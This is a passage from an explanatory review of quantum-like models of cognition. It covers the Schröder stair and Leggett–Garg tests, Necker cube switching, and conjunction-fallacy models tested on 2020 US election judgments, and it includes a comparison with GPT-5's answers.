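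## Perception: figures that can be seen in two ways

The students in the face experiment knew that they were making judgments. In the nineteenth century, the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that people also make judgments when they simply look at something, though they seldom notice it. According to his theory of unconscious inference, the signals from the eyes leave open what is out there, so the brain infers their likely cause without the viewer's knowledge or control. Helmholtz separated sensation, the signal, from perception, the interpretation, as Basieva and colleagues recount in their 2020 paper on biological systems. Mastrogiorgio (2022) gives the sunset as an example in *A Quantum Predictive Brain*. People know that the horizon is moving, yet they still see the sun go down behind a stationary horizon.

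The Schröder stair is a flat drawing of a staircase between two surfaces. Viewers can see the left surface in front and the right one behind, or the reverse. Both solid objects would produce the same lines, so in a Bayesian model the drawing is equally likely under either interpretation, and the posterior equals the prior. If experience of staircases makes "left in front" four times as probable as the reverse, the posterior is 80% to 20%. Tilting the drawing changes which object looks like an ordinary staircase, so the prior shifts with the angle.

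The previous view can matter too, since solid objects rarely turn inside out. In an illustrative case, if the two views are otherwise equally likely at some angle, but the viewer thinks the shape is three times as likely to have stayed the same as to have changed, the previous view has a probability of 75%. Bayes's rule alone doesn't explain why people see only one object at a time, or why their view flips while the drawing stays still. To explain these effects, modellers add other assumptions, such as noise in the signals.

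### A staircase at eleven angles

In *Violation of contextual generalization of the Leggett-Garg inequality*, Asano, Hashimoto and colleagues (2014) tested how people's perception of the stair depends on what they saw before. They showed 151 students at Tokyo University of Science the stair at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 degrees. At each angle, the students pressed a key to report which side was in front, with no time limit. Of these students, 55 saw the angles in random order, 48 in increasing order and 48 in decreasing order.

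The share who saw the left side in front varied with the angle and also with the order. Khrennikov (2015) plots it in *Quantum-like model of unconscious–conscious dynamics* as a separate curve for each group. At 40, 45 and 50 degrees, the shares differed by about 23 percentage points on average between the groups that a later reanalysis compared. (This average is worked out from the figures in the two papers.)

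### The Leggett–Garg inequality

In 1985 the physicists Anthony Leggett and Anupam Garg published a test of the assumptions that an object is always in a definite state and that an observer can measure that state without disturbing it. Their test uses measurements at three times. Asano and colleagues replaced the times with three angles of the stair.

Suppose that each viewer has a definite answer, left or right, at every angle, whichever order they see. If a viewer's answers at angles 1 and 3 differ, the answer at angle 2 must differ from one of them. With D₁₃ for the share of viewers whose answers at angles 1 and 3 differ, and D₁₂ and D₂₃ defined likewise,

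D₁₃ ≤ D₁₂ + D₂₃

Physicists usually score the answers as +1 and −1 and work with the correlation C, which is the average product of two scores. The product is +1 when the answers agree and −1 when they differ, so C = 1 − 2D. Substituting gives the Leggett–Garg inequality:

K = C₁₂ + C₂₃ − C₁₃ ≤ 1

A quantum-like model can break this inequality. Suppose the state starts on the "left" axis and turns by 30 degrees between one question and the next. By the Born rule, the answer changes over one step with a probability of sin² 30°, or 0.25. Without the middle question, the state turns by 60 degrees, and the answer changes with a probability of 0.75. This is more than 0.25 + 0.25, and K is 1.5. The middle question matters because answering it moves the state back onto an axis.

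Asano and colleagues let each correlation come from any of the three groups, which gives 27 combinations for each set of angles. K exceeded 1 in ten combinations for 0, 10 and 20 degrees, with a highest value of 1.250, and in three combinations for 40, 45 and 50 degrees, with a highest value of 1.167. They gave 1.250 a margin of error of ±0.213 with 80% confidence. By the same method, a 95% interval would be twice as wide and would include 1.

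The published values of K are precise enough to recover how many students gave different answers at each pair of angles, although the paper doesn't list these counts:

| Angles compared | Random order (55 students) | Rising, 0 to 90 (48) | Falling, 90 to 0 (48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 and 20 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 and 20 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 40 and 45 | 25 | 15 | 9 |
| 45 and 50 | 25 | 9 | 15 |
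| 40 and 50 | 24 | 22 | 20 |

The record value of 1.25 therefore depends on six students. It combines the random group's answers at 0 and 10 degrees and the falling group's at 10 and 20, where nobody changed their answer, with the rising group's at 0 and 20, where six of 48 students did. Within a single group, each student answered at all three angles, so K can't exceed 1 by the argument above, and violations can appear only when the correlations come from groups that saw different orders.

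The counts near 45 degrees are more informative about perception. In the random group, 13 of the 55 students gave one answer at 40 and 50 degrees and the other at 45, close to the quarter expected if everyone tossed a coin at each angle. Only one student in the rising group and two in the falling group did this. People held a stable view of the stair when it turned steadily, but not when the angles came in random order.

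### Memory or contextuality

Asano and colleagues conclude that the brain has no ready-made answer about the stair at a given angle and generates one that depends on context. They concede that answering a question disturbs a person's state of mind, so the violation can't show that viewers lacked a definite view beforehand. But they take the violation as a sign that a quantum-like model may describe the data better than a classical one.

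Classical viewers with a memory can also violate the inequality. Suppose that one viewer in eight switches views at 15 degrees when the stair's angle rises steadily from 0, but keeps the same view throughout in the other two orders. Everyone else always keeps the same view. Every viewer then has a definite view at every moment, yet K is exactly 1.25. This happens because the earlier figures directly influence later answers, so the three groups don't share one distribution of answers. Asano and colleagues note that a larger classical probability space, with the order as one of its variables, can hold all the data, but they object that it would be too unwieldy to use.

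Direct influence is so common in psychology that a useful test has to allow for it. Dzhafarov and Kujala (2016) describe one in *Probabilistic Foundations of Contextuality*. They treat answers at 45 degrees in the rising and falling orders as two different variables. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of the other see the left side in front. If the same people could have seen both orders, at least 20% of them would have answered differently in the two orders. The test is whether a single joint distribution can achieve this minimum at every angle at once and still reproduce the correlations within each group. If it can, direct influence is enough to explain the data; otherwise, they call the data contextual.

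With three angles, the test comes down to one subtraction. Let M be the sum, over the three angles, of the difference between the two groups' average scores. The data are contextual only if K − 1 is greater than M. (K here means the largest of four versions of the sum, which differ in where the minus signs fall.)

Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015) applied the test to the stair in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* They used the falling group for 40 and 45 degrees, the rising group for 45 and 50, and the random group for 40 and 50. K is 1.123 for this combination, but M is about 1.356, so the difference is −1.233, far below zero. The six students behind the value of 1.25 probably don't change the verdict. If all six switched in the same direction, the rising group's average score moved by 0.25 between 0 and 20 degrees, while the other two groups' scores didn't move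 over their own steps. M must then be at least 0.25, which accounts for the whole excess. (This last calculation is not from the paper.)

Dzhafarov and colleagues found no convincing contextuality in the other data they examined, including 73 pairs of poll questions, 23 ambiguous word combinations and experiments in which people matched shapes by eye. They don't regard this as evidence against quantum-like models. For two questions asked in both orders, the Lüders rule implies the QQ equality, which guarantees that the data will show no contextuality. The violation in the stair experiment, however, was the main argument for leaving classical probability, and it disappears once direct influence is taken into account.

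Contextuality in this strict sense may still occur in human choices. *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (2018) attributes the earlier failures to direct influence that was too strong, and reports experiments designed around the criterion. These experiments tested decisions rather than perception.

Another way to deal with direct influence is to avoid asking the earlier question. Waddup, Yearsley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Temporal Bell inequalities in cognition* by asking mock jurors only whether their verdict had changed between two points in a trial. About 400 people took part in each of two experiments, and each person answered one such question. In the second experiment, 14 of 82 jurors reported a change over the whole trial, compared with 4 of 108 over the first part and 4 of 85 over the second. A violation requires the share for the whole trial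 to exceed the other two combined. It did so by 9 points, but the 95% interval ran from −1 to 19. The first experiment showed no sign of a violation. It also remains unclear, even from the response times, whether people can judge a change without silently making two separate judgments.

### Perception as a measurement of sensation

Khrennikov's 2015 model treats Helmholtz's distinction between sensation and perception as an indirect measurement. The sensation is the system, which the viewer can't inspect, and the perception is the probe that the viewer reads. Each has its own state. For the first picture, the perception state starts as an equal superposition of "left" and "right", which represents complete uncertainty.

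1. The picture at the first angle changes the sensation state.
2. The sensation and perception states interact, so that each comes to depend on the other.
3. The viewer becomes aware of "left" or "right", with probabilities that the Born rule gives for the perception state.
4. The sensation state changes to fit the result, but it need not move all the way to an axis, as it would under the Lüders rule.
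5. The next picture acts on this changed sensation state, and the perception state starts from the view just seen instead of from uncertainty.

An invented example shows how the next view comes to depend on the last. Let the sensation state lie in a plane, halfway between a "left" and a "right" axis, and let the perception match the sensation nine times out of ten. The first view is then equally likely to be left or right. If it is left, the sensation state moves to coordinates of 0.95 and 0.32. The stair now tilts, which turns the sensation state by 20 degrees in the direction from the left axis towards the right one. The probability of seeing the left side in front at this second angle is 59% for someone who saw it the first time, and 10% for someone who saw the right side. (The example resets the perception state to uncertainty before the second picture. In Khrennikov's version the last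 view influences the next through the perception state as well.)

The model gives different probabilities when the angles come in a different order, so it can accommodate the three groups. But Khrennikov doesn't specify how much each angle changes the sensation or how sensation and perception interact, so the model doesn't predict what share of viewers will see the left side in front at any angle. Asano and colleagues mention an earlier quantum-like model that matches the stair data very well, though ordinary memory could produce the same shifts.

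### The Necker cube and the watched pot

The stair experiment changed the picture between answers. With the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube, people's view changes although the picture doesn't. They see the cube alternately from above and from below, switching 4 to 60 times a minute depending on the person. The time between switches varies but is most often about 3 seconds.

Atmanspacher, Filk and Römer explain the switching in *Quantum Zeno Features of Bistable Perception*. Their model has two axes, one for each view, and a state that turns steadily from one towards the other. Each act of perception is a measurement that puts the state back on an axis. In the earlier example, a state that turned 60 degrees unobserved had a 75% chance of giving the other answer. If the viewer also looks halfway through the turn, the chance of seeing the original view both times is 0.75 ×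 0.75, or 56%, instead of 25%. Frequent looks therefore slow the change, which physicists call the quantum Zeno effect.

The model links three times:

- ΔT is the time between one look and the next.
- T is the time after which the view has switched with a probability of one half.
- t₀ is the time an unobserved state would take to turn halfway, to 45 degrees.

If the state turns at speed g, the chance of a switch at each look is sin²(gΔT), which is close to (gΔT)² when the looks are frequent. There are T/ΔT looks in time T, and the chance that none of them brings a switch falls to one half when g²TΔT = ln 2. Since gt₀ = π/4, the speed drops out and

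t₀ = (π / 4√ln 2) × √(TΔT) ≈ 0.94 √(TΔT)

The researchers set T to the typical 3 seconds and ΔT to 30 milliseconds, the shortest gap at which people can reliably tell which of two events came first. These values give a t₀ of about 300 milliseconds, which is roughly how long a stimulus takes to become conscious according to many studies. The agreement is suggestive but loose, because T, ΔT and the time a stimulus takes to become conscious are all rough figures. Psychologists have proposed values from about 100 milliseconds upwards for the time to consciousness.

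A stronger test uses a cube that blinks on and off. Atmanspacher and colleagues assume that a long enough blank period takes the place of t₀. T should then grow with the square of the blank period, so doubling the blank should make each view last four times as long. They compared this prediction with data from Jürgen Kornmeier's 2002 doctoral thesis, which used three different display times, and from a 1966 experiment by Orbach, Zucker and Olson. The predicted curve fits the data very well if ΔT is 70 milliseconds. With that value, a blank of half a second gives a T of about 3.6 seconds, and a blank of one second gives about 14 seconds.

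This is the most specific prediction of any quantum-like model of perception described here, and it fits data from two laboratories with a single adjustable number. However, the researchers chose ΔT to fit the curve, and its value is more than twice the 30 milliseconds they had argued for, though they describe that figure as a lower limit. The basic model also gets the distribution of durations wrong. In this model, every look has the same small chance of producing a switch, about 0.7% with the original figures, so the shortest durations should be the most common, but the observed durations peak at about 3 seconds.

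Classical models can also explain why a brief blank makes a view more stable. *A functional theory of bistable perception based on dynamical circular inference* reproduces this effect and spontaneous switching without a quantum state. Quantum models of switching needn't use the Zeno mechanism, either. *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026) treats each switch as tunnelling through a barrier, and its neural network produces similar switching for the Necker cube and for Rubin's vase, a drawing that can also look like two faces.

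### Comparison with Bayesian models of perception

None of these studies of the stair or the cube compared the quantum-like model with a Bayesian model of perception fitted to the same data. The violation of the inequality rules out only a classical model in which the order of the figures has no influence, and no sensible Bayesian model of a turning staircase would assume that order has no influence.

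Researchers have fitted Bayesian models to people's perception of ambiguous figures, but have not compared them with quantum-like models. In *Circular inference in bistable perception*, Leptourgos, Notredame and colleagues (2020) showed versions of the Necker cube to 55 people, varying both the visual cues to depth and the instructions about what to expect. A simple Bayesian model failed because the effect of the cues depended on the instructions, whereas Bayes's rule implies that the two influences should combine in a fixed way. A model of circular inference, in which the brain counts the same information more than once as it passes between levels, fitted the answers well. *A predictive coding account of bistable perception* compares four classical models: one in which the brain corrects its own predictions, and three established ones based on tiring neurons, random noise and a mixture of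 the two.

The simple Bayesian model fails in the cube experiment, and a quantum-like model might explain why, since its update rule also differs from Bayes's. But a classical alternative already accounts for the failure, so a quantum-like model would have to fit the same answers better. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* (Tsuchiya, Bruza and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to conscious experience in general, but still lists order effects and violations of Bell inequalities as tests to be carried out. Either could result from one measurement directly influencing another.

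The stair data would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could fit both a Bayesian model with a memory for the last view and a fully specified version of Khrennikov's model to the answers of the students who saw the angles in random order. They could then test how well each model predicts the answers of the two groups who saw the stair turn steadily.

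## Probability judgments about combined events: Linda and the 2020 US election

Probability theory constrains how a person's probability judgments about related events fit together. Psychologists test whether people follow these constraints by asking them to rate single events and combinations of the same events. The best-known case comes from a 1983 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who had been active in the anti-nuclear movement, and ranked several statements about her by probability. They typically ranked "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" above "Linda is a bank teller".

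Judging Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller is an error called the conjunction fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In the disjunction fallacy, people judge "A or B" less probable than A or less probable than B.

The Linda result has persisted despite many attempts to explain it away. Some participants may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", which would make their ranking correct, but in most cases people still committed the fallacy when researchers added that option to the list. Rephrasing the problem so that people can count cases, as with Scandinavians who have blond hair and blue eyes, reduces the error but rarely removes it. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould understood the rule and still felt that Linda "can't be just a bank teller; read the description".

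### Linda as a vector

Busemeyer and colleagues explained both errors in 2011 with incompatible questions. A two-dimensional example shows how. One axis represents "feminist", and another, 72 degrees away, represents "bank teller". After the story, the reader's belief state lies 9 degrees from the feminist axis, on the side away from the bank-teller axis, so it is 81 degrees from the latter. The Born rule gives these probabilities:

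- "Feminist" has a probability of cos² 9°, or 0.976.
- "Bank teller" has a probability of cos² 81°, or 0.024.
- For "feminist and bank teller", the reader considers "feminist" first, with a probability of 0.976, and the belief state moves onto that axis. From there "bank teller" has a probability of cos² 72°, or 0.095. The product is 0.093.

"Feminist and bank teller" comes out almost four times as probable as "bank teller" alone. The belief state's projection onto the bank-teller axis has two parts, one through "feminist" and one through "not feminist", with signed lengths 0.305 and −0.149. If a reader considers only the bank-teller question, the parts partly cancel, and the probability is the square of their sum, 0.156² ≈ 0.024. If the reader first accepts that Linda is a feminist, only the first part remains, and the probability is 0.305² ≈ 0.093. In psychological terms, thinking of Linda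 as a feminist brings to mind ideas that make it easier to imagine her working in a bank.

The same numbers produce the disjunction fallacy. In the model, "feminist or bank teller" is true unless Linda is neither. The reader considers "not a bank teller" first (0.976) and then "not a feminist" (0.095). The product, 0.093, is the probability of neither, so the disjunction gets 0.907, which is lower than the 0.976 for "feminist" alone.

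Busemeyer and colleagues present this as a precise version of Tversky and Kahneman's similarity explanation. The squared length of a projection measures how much of the belief state the "feminist" subspace reproduces. Their full model uses larger subspaces because single axes make conditional probabilities symmetric. In the two-dimensional example, learning that Linda is a bank teller would cut the probability that she is a feminist from 0.976 to 0.095. In one illustration of the larger model, a reader considers whether Linda is a feminist, young or old, and gay or straight, which gives eight axes, four of them in the "feminist" subspace.

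### The likelier event comes first

The order of the two steps matters. A reader who started with "bank teller" would get 0.024 × 0.095, or 0.002, and would not commit the fallacy. Busemeyer and colleagues therefore assume that people consider the likelier event first, whatever the order in the question. They justify this with earlier work by Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein on how people prioritise information.

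This assumption makes the model testable. If A is the likelier event, the probability of "A and B" is P(A) × P(B after A). The second factor is at most 1, so the product can exceed P(B) but not P(A). The model therefore allows people to rate "A and B" above the less likely event (a single fallacy) but not above both events (a double fallacy). By the same reasoning, it allows them to rate "A or B" below the likelier event but not below both.

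In 2016, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues objected that the explanation works only if the questions about feminism and banking are incompatible, in which case people who answer them one at a time should show an order effect. The formulas also set a minimum size for this effect. When the question about feminism comes first, the share of respondents who say yes to "bank teller" must be at least P(feminist, then bank teller). In a fallacy, that probability is higher than the share who say yes when the "bank teller" question comes first, so asking about feminism first must raise the share by at least the size of the fallacy. In the example, the share rises from 0.024 to 0.115. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues asked such questions in both orders, did not find what the models predict, and concluded that quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy.

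Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, reply that order effects were missing for Linda only under a specific framing of the questions, and that other experiments in the same paper found them. They add that James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood found large order effects together with conjunction fallacies in 2018, when they asked about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton winning particular states. The two can therefore occur together, but the model requires an order effect wherever the fallacy occurs, so a single well-measured problem with the fallacy and no order effect would count against it. A defender would then have to argue that yes-no answers and numerical ratings come from different processes.

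### Noise in counting

Costello and Watts explain the conjunction fallacy with probability theory plus noise, a model they also applied to opinion polls. In this model, people estimate a probability by counting remembered or imagined examples, and they miscount each one with probability d. These errors move the average estimate towards one half, from P to (1 − 2d)P + d. For the fallacy, Costello and Watts also assume that combinations are harder to check, so the chance of a miscount rises to d + Δd.

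Suppose a reader's memory implies 5% for "Linda is a bank teller" and 4% for "Linda is a feminist bank teller", which is perfectly coherent. With d = 0.10 and Δd = 0.05, the average estimates are:

- bank teller: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 14%
- feminist bank teller: 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.15 = 17.8%

The extra noise pulls the estimate for the combined event further towards one half, past the estimate for the single event. Even without the extra noise, estimates vary from one occasion to the next, so people will often rank two probabilities this close in the wrong order.

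Huang and colleagues list several difficulties with the model. For probabilities above one half, noise pulls estimates down, so the model can't produce a conjunction fallacy in average estimates, yet Yearsley and Trueblood reported fallacies in that range. The model also raises the estimate for a plainly impossible event, such as a flying cat made of cheese outside the window. Finally, it works only if people draw a new set of examples for each question, because anyone who counted bank tellers and feminist bank tellers in the same set, with the same miscounts, could never find more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers.

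They also say that the model can't account for double fallacies, but its formula allows them when both events are improbable. If "feminist" had a probability of 6% in the example, its average estimate would be 14.8%, also below the 17.8% for the combination.

### The Bayesian sampler

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) derives the same averages for people who make no counting errors. Its example is the coconut shy, a fairground game in which players throw balls to knock coconuts off sticks. A sensible person who remembers a single throw, which succeeded, starts with a prior over possible success rates and adjusts it in light of that throw, rather than estimating the chance of success as one out of one, or 100%.

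For the prior, Zhu and colleagues use a beta distribution that treats success and failure alike and has one parameter, β. It works as if the person had already seen β successes and β failures. With S successes in N mental samples, the estimate is

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

One success in one throw, with β = 1, gives 2/3. Averaged over many possible samples, the estimate for an event with probability P is

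[N / (N + 2β)] × P + β / (N + 2β)

This is the noise formula with d = β/(N + 2β). Eight samples and β = 1 give d = 0.10, which again gives 14% for "bank teller". Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer samples for a combination, because they must check two facts each time. With four samples, the 4% for "feminist bank teller" becomes 19.3%.

In the noise model, the pull towards one half is a mistake, whereas in the Bayesian sampler it is a correction that makes estimates from small samples more accurate on average but can make them incoherent. The person who remembers one successful throw estimates 2/3 for "hit", 2/3 for "hit and knocked off" and 1/3 for "hit but not knocked off". The last two should add up to the first, 2/3, but they add up to 1.

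Conditional probabilities separate the models. Classical probability requires

P(A | B)P(B) + P(A | not B)P(not B) − P(A) = 0

The noise model predicts that people's average estimates will also satisfy this equation, whereas the Bayesian sampler allows them to deviate from it when A and B are strongly related. For example, if A and B each have a true probability of 10%, A has an 80% chance given B, and the prior and samples are those above, the left-hand side comes to about 0.05. Zhu and colleagues asked students about "icy" and "frosty" weather, which are rare and go together, and about "normal" and "typical" weather, which are common and go together. Across two experiments, their Bayesian sampler described the average ratings better than the noise model did.

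*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023), by the same group, applies a successor model to response times and confidence as well as probability ratings. The model's mental samples are not independent, because each tends to resemble the last.

### 78 questions about an election

Huang and colleagues designed a larger test of the quantum and Bayesian accounts. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, they recruited 1,451 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them $2.25 each for about 25 minutes. They excluded 289 participants who failed an attention check, gave incomplete answers or seemed to be bots, which left 1,162.

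Each participant considered three states, either Ohio, Missouri and Michigan or Georgia, Montana and Nevada, and made 78 judgments on a slider that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50. Six were simple, such as the probability that Joe Biden would win Ohio or that Trump would. These came first. The other 72 covered the three pairs of states, with 24 judgments for each pair:

- eight conjunctions, such as "Biden wins Ohio and Trump wins Michigan", in both word orders
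- eight disjunctions, such as "Biden wins Ohio or Trump wins Michigan", in both word orders
- eight conditionals, such as the probability that Biden wins Ohio if Trump wins Michigan

The researchers treated "Trump wins" as the negation of "Biden wins" and ignored other candidates. The judgments about a pair of events constrain one another, so a model must fit them all with the same few underlying probabilities.

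People often violated classical probability, committing a conjunction fallacy in 59.4% of the conjunctions and a disjunction fallacy in 53% of the disjunctions. Many of these were double fallacies, which the 2011 quantum model forbids. Huang and colleagues report that 62% of the conjunction fallacies were double, but Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, give 37% for 553 of the same participants, so one paper may have swapped the labels for single and double. On either count, people rated more than a fifth of all conjunctions above both of their parts.

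The answers to the simple questions were more surprising. The probabilities that Biden and Trump would each win a given state should add up to 1, or a little less if another candidate had a chance. Across all question types, they added up to more than 1 in 72% of cases, and the average total was about 1.2. Classical probability and the Born rule both require a total of 1, so neither kind of model can explain this without assuming that something distorts the ratings. Huang and colleagues suggest that a Trump supporter might accept that Biden would probably win Michigan but hesitate to give Trump a low number.

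People rated "A and B" almost the same as "B and A". The likelier-first rule predicts this because both events are on the screen at once. Any classical model also predicts it.

Careless answers are a concern. Someone who moved the slider to random positions would commit a conjunction fallacy two times out of three, and half of these would be double, because each of the three ratings is equally likely to be the highest. The observed rate of 59% is not far below that. Imannezhad and colleagues also report that the probabilities of the four possible results in two states, which should total 1, missed that total by 1.25 on average. Random slider positions would miss it by about 1.02. (The figures for random answers are calculations and do not come from either paper.)

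Randomness can't fully explain the answers, though. Random answers for Biden and Trump would total 1 on average, not the observed 1.2. Huang and colleagues also note that most people used a wide range of the scale, about 31 different positions on average. Still, a successful model of these data has to describe inattentive people as well as people who reason in an unusual way.

### The quantum sequential sampler

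People's ratings violated constraints that the 2011 model must satisfy, so Huang and colleagues built a two-stage model. The first stage produces subjective probabilities, and the second turns them into positions on the slider.

The first stage starts from three probabilities for each pair of events, P(A), P(B) and P(B | A), and adds an interference parameter, o. Suppose that A is the likelier event, with P(A) = 0.7, P(B) = 0.3 and P(B | A) = 0.5. The probability of "A, then B" is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which exceeds P(B) and so produces a conjunction fallacy. In a classical model, these numbers are impossible, since they leave 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05 for "B without A". The quantum model adds interference:

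P(not A, then B) = P(B) − P(A, then B) + 2o

With o = 0.03, this comes to 0.01, and the model allows the numbers. (The worked example and this form of the equation follow from the model's definitions.) Setting o to 0 turns the first stage into classical probability. Intermediate values let the model describe people between the two, and it uses the same o for all three pairs of states. The model normally satisfies the QQ equality, but when o reaches the limits of its range, the model switches to unreliable measurements called POVMs and may violate the equality.

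In the second stage, a person begins with a spread of possible ratings from 0 to 100, centred on 50. A parameter γ sets its shape. As the person thinks, the spread drifts. Ratings move up one point at a rate that grows with the subjective probability P, and down one point at a rate that grows with 1 − P. A parameter α sets how strongly P affects these rates, and a bias b can push all ratings upwards or downwards. When the person stops thinking, the spread gives the chance of each position on the slider. To a rough approximation, with α and b rescaled, the average rating is

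½ + α(2P − 1) + b

Adding the ratings of an event and its negation cancels the middle term and leaves 1 + 2b. A total of 1.2 therefore means the bias, b, adds about 10 points to every rating.

Huang and colleagues prefer this process to the Bayesian sampler's because people can stop when they feel ready or when time runs out, rather than having to decide in advance how many samples to draw. The researchers did not test this advantage, since they assumed that every judgment took the same time.

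### Comparing the models

The quantum sequential sampler has ten parameters for each person. Three are probabilities for single states, three are conditional probabilities, and the rest are o, γ, α and b. The Bayesian sampler has nine, because it replaces those last four with β and two sample sizes, one for combinations and one for everything else. Huang and colleagues also fitted a version of their quantum sequential sampler with o fixed at 0, which has nine parameters and is entirely classical.

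They scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit. They then ran two generalisation tests. In one they estimated each person's parameters from everything except the conjunctions and predicted the conjunctions. In the other they did the same with the disjunctions. Lower figures are better throughout:

| Model | Parameters | Criterion, all judgments | Misfit, unseen conjunctions | Misfit, unseen disjunctions |
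|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0 | 718.4 | | |
| Bayesian sampler | 9 | 662.9 | 231.2 | 204.7 |
| Sequential sampler, no interference | 9 | 618.3 | 185.8 | 217.0 |
| Quantum sequential sampler | 10 | 616.5 | 183.8 | 209.6 |

The quantum sequential sampler outperformed the Bayesian sampler by 46 points on average and fitted 66% of participants better. In the generalisation tests, it predicted conjunctions better for 79% of participants. It predicted disjunctions better for only 52%, and the Bayesian sampler had the lower average misfit on them.

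Almost none of the 46-point margin depends on quantum probability, because the classical version of the same model beats the Bayesian sampler by 45 points and interference adds less than 2. The gain comes from the second stage, in which ratings drift and have an upward bias. Interference helps more in the generalisation tests, where it lowers the misfit by 7 points on disjunctions and 2 on conjunctions, and improves the predictions for about 60% of people.

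The evidence for interference is clearer in some individuals. Adding o improved the fit significantly at the 5% level for 576 of the 1,162 participants, when about 58 would be expected by chance. At p < 0.00008, 95 remained. Huang and colleagues conclude that at least some people need quantum probabilities. But the test shows only that these people's ratings depart from classical probability in a way that o can fit. A classical model with extra noise or fewer samples for combinations would also shift the ratings of combinations, and the researchers did not include either feature in their classical version. They also observe that the answers of the most "quantum" participants spread more evenly across the scale than those of a typical classical participant, as careless answers would.

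The comparison with the Bayesian sampler also has a weakness, because Huang and colleagues changed the model to fit the slider data. In the original, people report the average of their updated beliefs, so when samples are few, only a few answers are possible and every other answer has a probability of zero. In the changed version, people report a random draw from those beliefs, which adds variability that Zhu and colleagues had not proposed.

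The Bayesian sampler's most serious failure may be easy to repair. It can't explain totals above 1 because its prior treats an event and its negation alike, which Zhu and colleagues chose for simplicity. With a prior of 3.5 imaginary successes and one imaginary failure, a person with eight samples would give Biden and Trump ratings that total (8 + 7)/(8 + 4.5) = 1.2 on average. This calculation is not from either paper. The change would add one parameter, giving the model ten, as many as its quantum rival. Like b, the new parameter would describe the bias without explaining it.

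The two models fit an older data set about equally well. Huang and colleagues refitted both to Zhu and colleagues' weather judgments and got scores of 1,607 for the Bayesian sampler and 1,610 for their own model. They suggest that people judge weather more classically because they are more familiar with it. They also note that participants in that study typed their answers, often rounded to multiples of five, and judged the same events repeatedly. They did not test the 2023 successor to the Bayesian sampler, which they say makes nearly the same average predictions and is not yet in a form that researchers can fit directly.

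### Reflection scores and sums that should equal 1

After the 78 judgments, participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test. Of the 1,162 participants, 386 solved none of the three puzzles and 280 solved all three. People with higher scores committed fewer fallacies of both kinds. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection and Normality Identities*, also tested whether each model could reproduce the way people's errors shrink as their scores rise.

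People's judged probabilities for an event and its negation should total 100, but the total averaged about 120 and fell by 8.5 points for each additional puzzle solved. This puts the total near 132 for people who solved none of the three puzzles and near 106 for those who solved all three. In the quantum sequential sampler, the total fell by 6.6 points per puzzle. In the noise model and the Bayesian sampler, it did not fall, since both fix the average total at 100.

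The researchers also examined combinations of ratings that should equal zero under probability theory. One of these, P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A), was well above zero and fell by 9 points per puzzle. All three models reproduced the direction of this trend, but the two classical models predicted deviations from zero that were too small.

Several combinations of people's probability estimates averaged near zero, even among people who solved no puzzles. One of them is Bayes's rule rearranged, P(A | B)P(B) − P(B | A)P(A). Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement with probability theory doesn't depend on deliberate calculation. It may not depend on reasoning about probability at all, because anyone who gave the same number to every question would score exactly zero.

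The study added 16 "normality identities", combinations that should total 1. The simplest adds up the four possible results in a pair of states. In the noise model this total is 1 + 2(d + Δd), with a maximum of 2 when every rating averages 50%. The Bayesian sampler has the same maximum. The average miss in the data of Imannezhad and colleagues was 1.25, so a typical participant's total was probably a little over 2, which neither model can produce even with extreme noise. Two other identities showed what the researchers call a "1 crossing" effect, which neither classical model can capture. One is P(A or B) + P(not A | not B)P(not B), which the noise model always puts at or just below 1.

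The quantum sequential sampler did best overall on the normality identities, but it also failed clearly in the follow-up. People's average for P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) stayed near zero at every reflection score, as the classical models predict, whereas the quantum sequential sampler's average rose by 0.9 points per puzzle. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the likelier-first rule, which stops the interference in "and" from cancelling the interference in "or". The rule lets the model produce conjunction fallacies, but it also prevents the model from reproducing one of the most reliable regularities in people's ratings. They conclude that none of the three models is fully adequate.

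Huang and colleagues interpret the reflection scores by linking classical probability with deliberate thought and quantum probability with intuition, though they call the idea speculative. But the test also picks out people who are not paying attention. Someone who rushes through 78 slider questions for $2.25 will probably rush through the test's three puzzles too, and would then score low and commit many fallacies however they represent probability.

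### The same questions for GPT-5

Imannezhad and colleagues gave the 78 questions to GPT-5, OpenAI's August 2025 language model. They ran it 553 times, each time with the age, sex, education and home state of one human participant, and gave it only its last seven answers as context. GPT-5 committed a conjunction fallacy in 18.8% of cases, against 58.5% for the matched people, and 99.5% of its fallacies were single. Its probabilities for Biden and Trump almost always added up to exactly 1. Runs with more conjunction fallacies also had more disjunction fallacies (a correlation of 0.97, against 0.03 among people). This pattern fits the 2011 quantum model better than the noisy quantum sequential sampler, as the 2011 model forbids double fallacies, keeps totals at 1 and traces both errors to one source. The researchers warn that the correlation could arise because GPT-5's errors were so rare.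 The totals of 1 also have a simpler explanation, because the six questions about single states came first and the model still had its answer for Biden when it rated Trump. Information about the real result does not seem to explain GPT-5's coherence, since it made fewer errors about an imagined election in 2028.

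## Which classical models the evidence rules out

All but one of the cases in the table compare the quantum-like model with a particular classical model, and the result depends heavily on which classical model is used.

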